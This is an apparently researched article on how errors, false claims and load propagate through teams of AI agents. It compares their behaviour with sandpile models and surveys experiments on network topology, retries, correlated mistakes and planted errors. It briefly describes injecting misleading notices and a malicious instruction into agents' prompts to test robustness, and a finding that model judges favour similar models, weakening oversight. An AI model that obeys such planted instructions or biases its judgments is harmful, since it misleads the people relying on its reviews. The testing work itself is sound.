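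| p | New topplings at home | New topplings in the other sandpile | New errors at home | New errors in the other module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

As p increases from 0 to 1, the sandpile total stays at one, but the total for claims rises from 0.9 to 1.2. The claims total passes one at p = 1/3 and is lowest at p = 0, so zero is the safest value for claims.

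The result would change if agents with more inputs gave less weight to each. If the adoption rate were inversely proportional to the number of inputs, the total would stay at 0.9 for every p. Outside links would then lower the home figure, as they do in the sandpile, but by diluting the false claim among other messages rather than carrying it away.

There is also no obvious reason for a team's branching number to settle at one. A sandpile returns to that value because sand builds up while avalanches are small. Jamshidi estimated the branching number for false claims in teams of six agents that answered 1,317 questions over five rounds. It was 1.08 without defences and 0.81 when the system checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated some of them. Although 1.08 happens to be close to one, a sandpile would respond to such defences by filling up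 until large avalanches returned.

### Corrections travel too

In the sandpile, a grain sometimes vanishes on its way to a neighbour, roughly as a false claim does when a checker stops it. But agents can also send corrections, whereas nothing in a sandpile travels along the links and undoes earlier topplings. For example, if the second researcher finds the original table, the right figure can reach a writer that has already accepted the wrong one.

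Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 short chains in which each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. They scored hallucination from 0 to 1 by combining a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed unsupported details more often than they corrected mistakes. Even so, the result counts against the idea that errors must grow as they pass along a chain.

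### Tasks, requests and retries

Work is much more like sand, because a checker with too many drafts has less to do after handing half of them to a second checker.

Unlike sand, work can multiply when a system is overloaded. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes how this happens with retries. A brief shock slows a server, so its clients time out and resend their requests. The repeated requests keep the server overloaded even after real demand has fallen below its capacity. Engineers call a failure that outlasts its temporary trigger a metastable failure. At worst, according to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the retries spread to several services.

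Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, saw this happen when requests moved from one AI provider to another. They simulated failures of the main provider during 100 simultaneous conversations, and their system redirected the requests to a second provider with a strict rate limit. The system retried refused requests at fixed intervals, which kept the second provider locked out and brought the whole system down. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such failures that draws on the same tests, simulates a limit of 15 requests a minute. If 100 conversations each retried once a second, they would send 6,000 requests in that minute. Pandey and Singh solved the problem by making the system wait longer after each refusal and adding a random delay, so the retries no longer arrived together.

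Agents can overload a provider in this way without exchanging messages. *From 429s to Guardrails*, a report by the small firm ncubelabs on its own incident, describes many agents sharing a provider key, so all their requests counted towards the same limit. When the provider began refusing requests, the agents' retries added to the load.

### A ten-minute surge with lasting effects

The most detailed case involves the servers that run agents' models. An agent resends its growing conversation with every call. The server stores its calculations for the earlier text in a cache, so it only has to process the new part. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, 2026) replayed 216 recorded agent tasks in which the median prompt had 25,600 tokens (short pieces of text) and 98% of the text repeated the previous call.

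They started an average of 3.3 tasks a minute, which the server could handle easily, and then doubled the rate for ten minutes. Over the next hour, useful output was 17 tasks, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. When the rate rose by only a third, the server recovered within 20 minutes.

During the larger surge, so many tasks were in progress that their conversations no longer fitted in the cache. The server deleted some agents' stored calculations and had to repeat them when those agents came back. This slowed every task, so tasks stayed in progress longer and took up even more of the cache. The amount of text to process rose from 2,500 tokens a second to at least 28,000, although new tasks were arriving at the old rate again.

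To confirm this explanation, the researchers sent a burst of short tasks and, when the burst was over, stopped the 65 that were still running. Service recovered within two minutes. When they instead let the remaining tasks finish, the backlog kept growing even after the last one was done.

As in a sandpile, there was little warning before the surge, and the usual measures of load showed plenty of spare capacity. The cache also failed abruptly. It still supplied about 80% of the repeated text as the conversations outgrew it, but only about 30% once they reached roughly twice its size.

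The server also had something like a neighbouring sandpile, because it read prompts on one processor and wrote answers on another, each with its own memory. Lu and colleagues built a system that stores part of the cache in the writing processor's idle memory and returns it when that processor needs it. Together with fixed task priorities, this raised useful output by 20% to 70% over the best existing method they tested. But the connection between the processors had also done harm after the surge, when requests waiting for the reading processor held two thirds of the writing processor's memory, which halved the number of answers that could be in progress there.

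### Queues and crowded context windows

Backlogs also form inside teams. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor describes twenty coding agents that claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. They spent most of their time waiting for the lock and did only as much work as two or three agents would. In a later design, an agent added to check quality and settle conflicts became another bottleneck.

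Cursor then had some agents plan tasks and others carry them out without talking to one another, which let hundreds work at once. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle". But this is one company's experience of getting work done, and it offers little evidence about rare, large failures.

The text in an agent's context window, which is the amount a model can read at once, is like load in that it takes up limited space, and like a claim in that agents copy it when they send it. If six agents in a mesh each write 2,000 tokens a round, every agent receives 10,000. In a chain with messages running both ways, no agent receives more than 4,000. Each added link gives a sandpile node room for one more grain, but it doesn't enlarge an agent's context window.

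### Failing together without any links

When thirty agents give the same wrong answer, the error may look like a cascade even if they have never exchanged a message. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail from a shared cause. This has no counterpart in the sandpile model, where grains land one at a time on random nodes.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much copies of one model err together. They gave 15 models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated, and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies that hadn't communicated. If N agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the team is worth

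N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. The correlation between copies of the same model was about 0.906, so 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent agents. Between different models it was 0.591, which makes 30 agents worth about 1.7.

Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. All the models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current systems.

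Larger models also share mistakes. The 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cite for how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It applies to one set of 71 models, for which chance would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

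Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after adjusting for chance agreement, which can be high: two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. If the heat-pump checker runs on a model similar to the researcher agent's, it may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

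Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the risk that all the models are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would make every model look wrong. Even so, the gap is a reason to measure directly how often all the models fail together.

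Whether a vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that if they are scattered, the right answer can get the most votes even when most agents are wrong. The wrong answers were concentrated in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

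Agents that run on different models can still make the same errors when they share the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three different models to decide how real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. The vote was less accurate than that, typically because the models relied on the same unclear or misleading sources.

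Cutting links can't prevent failures like these, and it may remove the only way an agent with better evidence could correct the others. Running the same agents without links shows how many of their shared errors come from a common cause.

### The search for sandpile statistics

Some researchers have looked for signs that groups of agents behave like sandpiles, moving towards a branching number of one without anyone tuning them. This is called self-organised criticality. A power law in event sizes is the usual first clue, but many other processes also produce power laws.

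Venkatesh and Cui analysed about 1.5 million coordination events in teams of 8 to 512 agents for *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*. Event sizes followed truncated power laws, so the largest were rarer than a pure power law would predict. The exponents ranged from 2.16 for contradictions of a single claim to 2.71 for merges, in which an agent combines several claims. The exponent for the total activity that followed from one claim was 2.22.

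These exponents are well above the sandpile's 3/2. With an exponent of 2.22, events at least 100 times as large are about 275 times rarer even before the truncation, compared with ten times rarer in the sandpile. Sandpiles on networks with enormous hubs can have exponents of up to 2, but only 4 of the 64 combinations of event, task and topology that Venkatesh and Cui list have exponents below 2.

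They also found a simpler explanation for the large events. Agents tended to return to claims that had already attracted attention, which drew still more activity to those claims. This could produce a heavy tail without any build-up and release of load. The largest cascades grew by about 80% with each doubling of the team, but this is close to the growth expected from drawing more events from the same distribution, so it isn't separate evidence of a critical state.

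More importantly, the events aren't errors. They have some connection with failure, since 68% of the runs with the most intense coordination failed, and merging fell behind as cascades grew. (Venkatesh and Cui also tested an intervention that triggers merging.) But difficult tasks could cause both more activity and more failures.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) tested this more directly on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The number of comments per post had a heavy tail, but the discussions did not have the shape of a critical branching process. In such a process, a discussion with four times as many comments should be about twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook, it was only about 15% deeper but more than four times as wide, because agents mostly replied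 to the original post rather than to one another.

*World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027), a paper for a May 2027 conference, studied errors within single agents. In 22 experiments, Song and Cai compared the task state implied by an agent's actions with the true state. They called an unbroken run of steps with a large error an avalanche. The length of an avalanche measures how long one agent stays wrong, not how many other agents it misleads.

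The largest avalanches grew from size 7 to size 490 as one type of puzzle got longer. The average gap between runs that had started almost alike rose from 0.12 at the lowest level of dependence between steps to about 1.9 at the next, and stayed near 1.9 at higher levels.

Other results fit a critical state less well. In a simulated shop, a model explained part of the clustering by assuming only that one error makes the next more likely. Early signs of strain there also predicted later failure poorly, scoring 0.616 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well. Song and Cai conclude that their evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

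None of these three studies counts how many agents in a team adopt the same false claim, so they can't test whether errors follow a sandpile's power law.

### Which parts of the sandpile argument carry over

| Part of the argument | Work | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sending it on relieves the sender | Yes, for tasks and redirected requests | No |
| The total doesn't grow as it spreads | Not if retries or repeated calculations add to it | No, each recipient gets a copy |
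| A neighbouring group can protect the first | Yes, if it has spare capacity | Only by sending corrections or diluting the claim |
| Trouble can come back from the neighbour | Yes | Yes |
| The branching number returns to one by itself | Not shown | Not shown |

A few links between groups are therefore easiest to justify for sharing work. Two modules with separate request limits could take on each other's overflow, as long as neither can send enough to overwhelm the other. Even then, the number of links that worked best in the sandpile simulations wouldn't apply, because the simulations assume that load doesn't multiply, and retries multiply it.

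A designer can also couple agents differently for sharing work than for sharing claims. An overloaded heat-pump checker could pass a draft and the original sales table to the other checker, but not its own verdict. This would reduce the first checker's load without letting its verdict influence the second's.

An intermediate level of coupling could still be best for claims, but for a different reason. The first few links might bring most of the useful corrections, and further links might mainly repeat what an agent has already read. Whether this happens depends on how agents respond to extra messages, which the sandpile model can't predict.

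## How does the pattern of links change how far one agent's error travels?

Several research groups have built models specifically for errors among AI agents and tested them by planting an error and following it through the team. In these experiments, the pattern of links affects how far the error travels, but which agent it starts with and how readily the others believe what that agent sends them often matter more.

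### A model of adoption and recovery

Xie and colleagues treat a false claim much like an infection. The adoption rate, β, applies separately to each link in each round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim by the next round, for example because it checks a source. If sᵢ is the chance that agent i holds the claim now, its chance in the next round is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)],

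where the product Π runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim but picks it up from at least one of the others.

Suppose one agent in a mesh of six is wrong, the adoption rate is 30% and the recovery rate is 10%. After one round, the expected number of wrong agents is 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.4. After two rounds it is about 3.9.

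The formula leaves out the effect of correct messages, which matters for coupling. Each wrong message makes an agent more likely to adopt the error, but the recovery rate is the same whether the agent reads one colleague's output or five. Under the formula, a second researcher who sent the heat-pump team's writer the right sales figure would make no difference.

### When an error grows

While few agents hold the claim, the formula becomes simpler, and the error grows from round to round if

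β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of possible routes grows with each extra step. In a mesh of six, an error can take 5 routes of one step, 25 of two steps and 125 of three steps, so the spectral radius is 5. From the hub of a six-agent star, the numbers are 5, 5, 25 and 25, because every second step has to return to the hub. That is a fivefold increase every two steps, or √5 ≈ 2.24 per step.

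The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the network's matrix, which has a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere. For the mesh, multiplying the matrix by a column of ones gives a column of fives, so 5 is an eigenvalue, and no other is larger.

| Pattern of six agents | Spectral radius | Adoption rate above which errors grow, if δ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | None |
| Two-way chain | 1.80 | 5.5% |
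| Two-way star | 2.24 | 4.5% |
| Two modules of three, joined by one link | 2.41 | 4.1% |
| Mesh | 5 | 2.0% |

The two-way star has a higher spectral radius than the two-way chain, although both have five links, because errors keep returning to the hub.

Adding a link never lowers the spectral radius, so if the two rates stay fixed, fewer links are always at least as good under this condition. An intermediate number of links could be the optimum only if the adoption rate fell, or the recovery rate rose, as agents gained links.

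### Why an error can fill a chain without growing

To fit the two rates, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and let them exchange messages for five rounds. They counted an agent as having adopted the codeword if its output contained an exact match. They ran 20 trials of each pattern of links.

| Pattern of five agents | Spectral radius | Fitted adoption rate | Fitted recovery rate | Agents with the codeword at the end |
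|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links running back | 0 to 1.73, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The first row appears to contradict the condition. The chain's matrix contains only forward links, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition rules out growth at any adoption rate. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

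The condition describes the long run. In a one-way chain, an agent's error can't come back to it from the agents it misled. Once the first agent drops the claim, it doesn't pick it up again, and the others eventually drop it too. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent's chance of still holding the claim takes about 138 rounds to halve, and the experiment lasted five rounds.

In the meantime, the codeword needs only one pass along the chain to reach everyone. If each hand-off succeeds 96% of the time, the average share of the five agents that end up with it is

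(1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + 0.96³ + 0.96⁴) / 5 ≈ 92%.

The spectral radius measures how much an error grows through feedback, when it returns to agents and spreads again. A pipeline that runs once has no such feedback, so its designer needs to know instead how many agents an error reaches before the work is finished.

The condition isn't much help with the other patterns either. In the mesh, β × ρ is about 1.5, some 60 times the recovery rate, so the adoption rate could fall a long way before the condition predicted safety. The condition can also predict growth when an error barely spreads. When the researchers added a strict layer of message checks to a four-agent star, the fitted adoption rate fell to 0.04 and the recovery rate to zero. The condition still held, but the error reached only 4% coverage. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

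The fitted curves match the measurements closely, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The fit gives all five agents the same initial chance of having the codeword, equal to the share that had it after the first round. It therefore doesn't test whether the model can follow an error that starts with one particular agent.

The fitted adoption rate fell from 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads at most one other, to 0.37 in the mesh, where each reads four. If all four already had the codeword, an agent in the mesh would still pick it up 84% of the time in one round. Each link therefore seems to have had less influence when there were more of them, but the reduction was not enough to make the mesh safe. The evidence is limited because copying a meaningless codeword is different from believing a claim.

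### Errors planted in six frameworks

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues used six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. They planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents relied on it.

| Framework | Pattern | Agents | Average final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
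| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The pattern of links mainly changed how the error spread over time. The error moved down the chains one agent at a time, spread to all the workers in a star at once after the hub adopted it, and reached every agent in the meshes within three messages. Including a reviewer in some teams didn't reliably stop it.

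These runs can't show which pattern is safest, because almost all of them reached the maximum. The researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are built to follow, so it was probably much more likely to be adopted than an ordinary mistake. Differences between patterns would be easier to see with an error that agents sometimes reject.

### Hubs and leaves

Changing where the error started made a much larger difference. In the two star frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted the error in either the hub, which coordinates the team, or a leaf, one of the workers.

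| Framework | Coverage from the hub | Coverage from a leaf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The adoption model predicts the direction of this difference but underestimates its size. In a four-agent star, the model predicts that an error that starts at the hub should initially spread about 1.7 (√3) times as strongly as one that starts at a leaf. The measured ratios are several times larger.

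One likely reason is that the model uses the same adoption rate in both directions. A worker usually treats a message from its coordinator as an instruction, while the coordinator treats the worker's reply as a result to judge. Errors can therefore pass easily from coordinator to worker but rarely from worker to coordinator.

Part of the gap may also come from runs in which the chosen worker never repeated the error, rather than from the pattern of links. One agent in a team of four is 25% of the team, so if the leaf figures are shares of all the agents, this must have happened often. In LangGraph, it could happen if the coordinator didn't call on that worker.

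If each of the four agents were equally likely to make the first mistake, average coverage would be about 37% in CrewAI and 32% in LangGraph. But the coordinator would make one in four of those mistakes, and its mistakes would reach the whole team. A designer who wants to avoid large cascades should worry most about errors by the coordinator or in the brief it receives.

### Adding up the routes

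For a pipeline that runs a fixed number of steps, a designer can estimate reach by adding up every route from the error to the final answer. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, do this with a model they call REPA. It works in four steps:

1. Run the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have a separate language model compare the two runs and score, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores for false facts, unsupported claims, unfaithfulness to sources and straying from the task.
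3. Use many such pairs to estimate how strongly each agent's input responds to changes in the messages it receives, and how strongly its output responds to changes in its input.
4. For a new question, measure only the change where the error enters. Multiply the responses along each route to the final answer, then add up the routes.

Suppose the heat-pump researcher's notes go to the writer and the checker, who both report to the editor. The writer passes on 50% of any change in the notes, and the editor passes on 60% of any change in the draft, so this route passes on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the change. The checker passes on 20% of any change in the notes, and the editor passes on 50% of what the checker sends, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, for a total of 0.40. If the error changes the notes by 0.8, the predicted change in the final report is 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32.

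The general version puts the response along each link into a matrix W and calculates

1 + W + W² + … + Wᴸ,

where L is the number of links in the longest route. (The 1 stands for the identity matrix, which covers an error that enters at the last agent.) If agents exchange drafts several times, REPA treats each turn as a separate step. No route can then loop back on itself, so the sum always ends. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero under this method too, but its predicted reach can still be large.

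Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They used six workflows:

- a sequence, or chain
- parallel agents that vote
- a debate
- a hierarchy
- a feedback loop with a limited number of rounds
- a mesh

REPA ranked the test conditions by how much the final answer would change more accurately than direct regression, which predicts the final change directly from the initial one. The rank correlation between predictions and measurements averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, where 1 is a perfect ranking. However, REPA's typical error in the size of the change was only slightly smaller, at about 0.23 compared with 0.25.

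The regression also used less information than REPA. For each team, it applied the same formula wherever the error entered, while REPA used information about which agents had received the error. Some of REPA's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from measuring each agent's response. The scores also aren't fully independent of the experiment, because the scoring model received information about the planted error, although it was instructed not to use it as evidence.

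REPA kept some of its ranking ability across subjects. In ten question sets, on topics from DNA to the Roman Empire, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

REPA has two limits as a guide to how tightly to couple agents. It predicts how much an answer changes, not how wrong it becomes. It also never allows a negative response, so one route can't cancel the error that another brings. If a designer adds a link and keeps the old estimates for everything else, the predicted change can only stay the same or rise. The designer would see the benefit of a link that carries corrections only after measuring the agents again with that link in place.

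### One agent exposed, or all of them

Yu and colleagues also measured how often the teams' final answers were right. In some runs, they put a factual error in the material the whole team shared. In others, they gave the error to just one agent.

On average across the six workflows, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The second figure is the better measure of how far errors travel over links, because the shared error could mislead agents without passing between them.

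The workflow made a large difference for one of the smaller models. With the shared error, its accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback workflow. The largest model started with higher accuracy in every workflow but lost between 21 and 33 points in each. A better model therefore didn't make the teams more robust to an error in their common material.

The small loss from a single exposed agent may understate the danger in more capable teams. The smaller model's mesh and feedback teams got most questions wrong even without a planted error, which left fewer correct answers for an error to spoil.

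### The adoption rate depends on the number of links

A model that assumes the same adoption rate for every agent can be badly wrong when some agents have many more links than others. Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using a small language model, Mistral 7B. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too.

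When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Both cases have the same fraction of contacts sharing, so these agents don't follow the rule in Watts's model, where only the fraction matters. Agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of their contacts had, while for agents with 152 contacts about 10% was enough.

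A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the agent passed it on 82% of the time. For each of the other three posts, the rate was no more than 23%.

Baumann and Starnini then tried to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents. Their predictions closely matched the full simulations when they used each agent's response at its actual number of contacts, but were wrong when they averaged the responses over different numbers of contacts, especially in networks with hubs. In those networks, the averaged version predicted that almost any starting group would set off a cascade through most of the network, while the detailed version predicted that a cascade would need between 4% and 13% of agents to share the post at the start.

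The averaging error disappears when every agent has the same number of links, so a single adoption rate is a safer simplification for a mesh than for a star. The numbers don't apply directly to factual mistakes, because the agents posted opinions and were prompted to maximise engagement.

### Chains in which later agents improve the answer

A chain doesn't always pass errors on as faithfully as it passed on the codeword. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, the average hallucination score fell from the first agent to the last. They also matched the claims in each answer with those in the next and recorded what happened to each claim.

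| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Stayed wrong | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Became less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Became more wrong | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Disappeared | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Was right, but the next agent spoiled or removed it | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

About half of the flawed claims stayed at least partly wrong after the first hand-off, and about 44% did after the second. If the two hand-offs are independent, about 23% of flawed claims would survive both in some form. The table also shows that later agents deleted some material and introduced errors into some correct claims, which helps to explain why factual accuracy slipped while hallucination fell.

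Passing work along explains only part of the fall in the score. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so a difference between positions could come from the models themselves. A further test ran the same three models in all six orders, which helps to separate the two effects.

| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination score in the two possible orders |
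|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 |

GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, with no earlier answers to read, and about 0.33 when it went last. Lower scores are better, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped. This improvement is a little over half of the fall in the main experiment, and the rest probably comes from ending with a model that scores better on this measure. The order of the models can therefore change the final result even when the number of links stays the same.

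The difference from the codeword experiment probably comes from whether agents could detect the error. An agent has no reason to doubt a random codeword, but these chains answered questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and vaccines, where a later model may well be able to detect a false claim. The heat-pump sales figure is in between, because the writer can't detect the error from the number alone but could find the right figure in the original table.

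### Agreement in large populations

Teams of three to six agents are too small to show how an idea spreads across a large network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents. To make this practical, they replaced live models with tables of how four models respond to different histories.

The agents played a naming game in which two linked agents each chose one of two words and scored points if the words matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Neither word was correct, so the game measures how a population agrees on a convention, not whether it gets a fact right.

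For three of the four models, populations with more links per agent usually agreed faster. With only four links per agent, populations of QwQ-32B agents took between 1.3 and 12 times as long to agree as when every agent could meet every other agent. With 16 links per agent, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from a small fraction of the possible links.

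In one case, a sparse network produced agreement where full connection didn't. Populations based on Llama 3.1 never settled on "young" or "old" when every agent could meet every other, but always did when each agent had four fixed links. The effect vanished when the researchers kept reshuffling the links, so it depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. The pattern of links could also change which word won. With GPT-4o, "she" usually beat "he" under full connection, but "he" usually won when each agent had four links.

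Passaro and colleagues then tested how easily a minority could overturn an established convention. They made some agents always use the other word, and looked for the smallest share of these agents that would convert the population at least half the time. In a network with hubs, the median share was about 3% if these agents occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest links. In a network whose agents had more similar numbers of links, the shares for the same placements were closer together, at 6%, 13% and 15%.

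These results are consistent with the hub and leaf experiments in much smaller teams, although a stubborn agent is a harsher test than one that makes a single mistake and can still correct it.

Adding links can make one model's population harder to mislead and another's easier. For Phi-4, overturning a convention took 26% to 29% of agents, placed at random, when every agent was linked to every other, but only 10% to 13% when each had four links. GPT-4o showed a smaller difference in the same direction. For Llama 3.1, overturning the convention it preferred took a larger minority in the sparse network, about 31% compared with 24% in the fully connected one.

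## Do agent teams work best at an intermediate density of links?

Average accuracy may be highest at an intermediate density, but in most tests the difference is only a point or two. Planted errors usually spread more as designers add links. Neither finding is a test of the sandpile result, which is about rare large failures and links between groups.

### Six agents and 1,000 exam questions

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for an intermediate optimum. The researchers gave multiple-choice exam questions to teams of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles. They started with a mesh of 15 one-way links and removed links at random until only a five-link chain was left.

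The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer to 500 questions that the team normally got right, and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. They also gave one agent the right answer to another 500 questions that the team normally got wrong, and checked whether the team's final answer became right. Wrong answers had the most influence in the mesh and up to 19% less in the chain. The mesh also gave right answers 10.5% more influence than the chain, where they had the least. The team's accuracy on the exam peaked between these two extremes, but Shen and colleagues only plot the peak and don't state its size.

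These percentages probably understate the effect of links. The researchers' score divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links, which lowers the mesh's score more than the chain's. If the percentages are relative changes and all six agents are equally influential, removing this adjustment implies that a wrong answer from one agent would change the team's answer about 55% less often in the chain than in the mesh. A right answer would correct the team's answer about twice as often in the mesh as in the chain.

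Accuracy peaks at an intermediate density only because the two kinds of influence, neither of which peaks there, pull in opposite directions. The position of the peak depends on how often a lone agent is wrong or right. Suppose six agents each answer correctly 60% of the time, independently. Teams with exactly one wrong agent are then about five times as common as teams with exactly one right agent. At 90%, they are more than 6,000 times as common. Links that spread a lone right answer are therefore less useful to better agents, so the best density for GPT-3.5 may be too high for a stronger model. However, real agents tend to find the same questions hard, which makes lone right answers more common than this calculation suggests.

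Shen and colleagues also compared fixed patterns on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, using GPT-4o in teams of four to six agents.

| Pattern | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.8% |
| Mesh | 82.2% |
| Tree | 83.4% |
| Chain | 84.5% |
| Random network | 85.3% |

The random network, which is denser than the chain and sparser than the mesh, beat both on four of the six tests. On average, it led the chain by less than one point.

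Where the links go seems to matter more than how many there are. The researchers trained a system to choose a different set of links for each question, with many links around agents likely to be right and few around agents likely to be wrong. The system averaged 91.4%, six points more than the random network. When the researchers put a malicious instruction into one agent's prompt, the system lost about 1.2%. Chains and trees lost up to 11.8%, so sparse patterns are not always robust.

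GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old models, and accuracy is not the same as cascade risk. The 2026 review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* repeats the conclusion that moderately sparse teams do best, but it cites Shen and colleagues for this and adds no new measurements.

### A minimum for accuracy and a maximum for contagion

A middle range can also result when one requirement sets a minimum number of links and another sets a maximum. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, require each agent to have enough links to reach a target accuracy by majority vote, but few enough that a false claim dies out.

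Their example has 32 agents. Each agent forms its own view, which is right 65% of the time, independently of the others. It then reads one message from each neighbour and goes with the majority, breaking ties at random. The table shows how accuracy rises with the number of links.

| Links per agent | Views in the vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 76.5% |
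| 8 | 9 | 82.8% |
| 16 | 17 | 90.1% |
| 24 | 25 | 94.0% |
| 30 | 31 | 95.8% |

If the target is 90%, every agent needs at least 16 links. With 15, the chance is only 88.7%.

The upper limit comes from the branching number. In the example, a mistaken agent exposes each neighbour to its claim an average of 0.12 times before it corrects itself. An exposed agent adopts the claim with chance q, which Niu and colleagues call susceptibility. If every agent has k links, one error therefore causes an average of

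k × 0.12 × q

new errors. Keeping this number below one means keeping k below 1 / (0.12 × q).

| Susceptibility | Branching number at 16 links | Upper limit on links | Workable number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12.5 | None |

At 1/6, the upper limit has no effect because an agent in a team of 32 can have at most 31 links. At 1/3, only a middle range of link counts works. At 2/3, errors grow in any network that is accurate enough.

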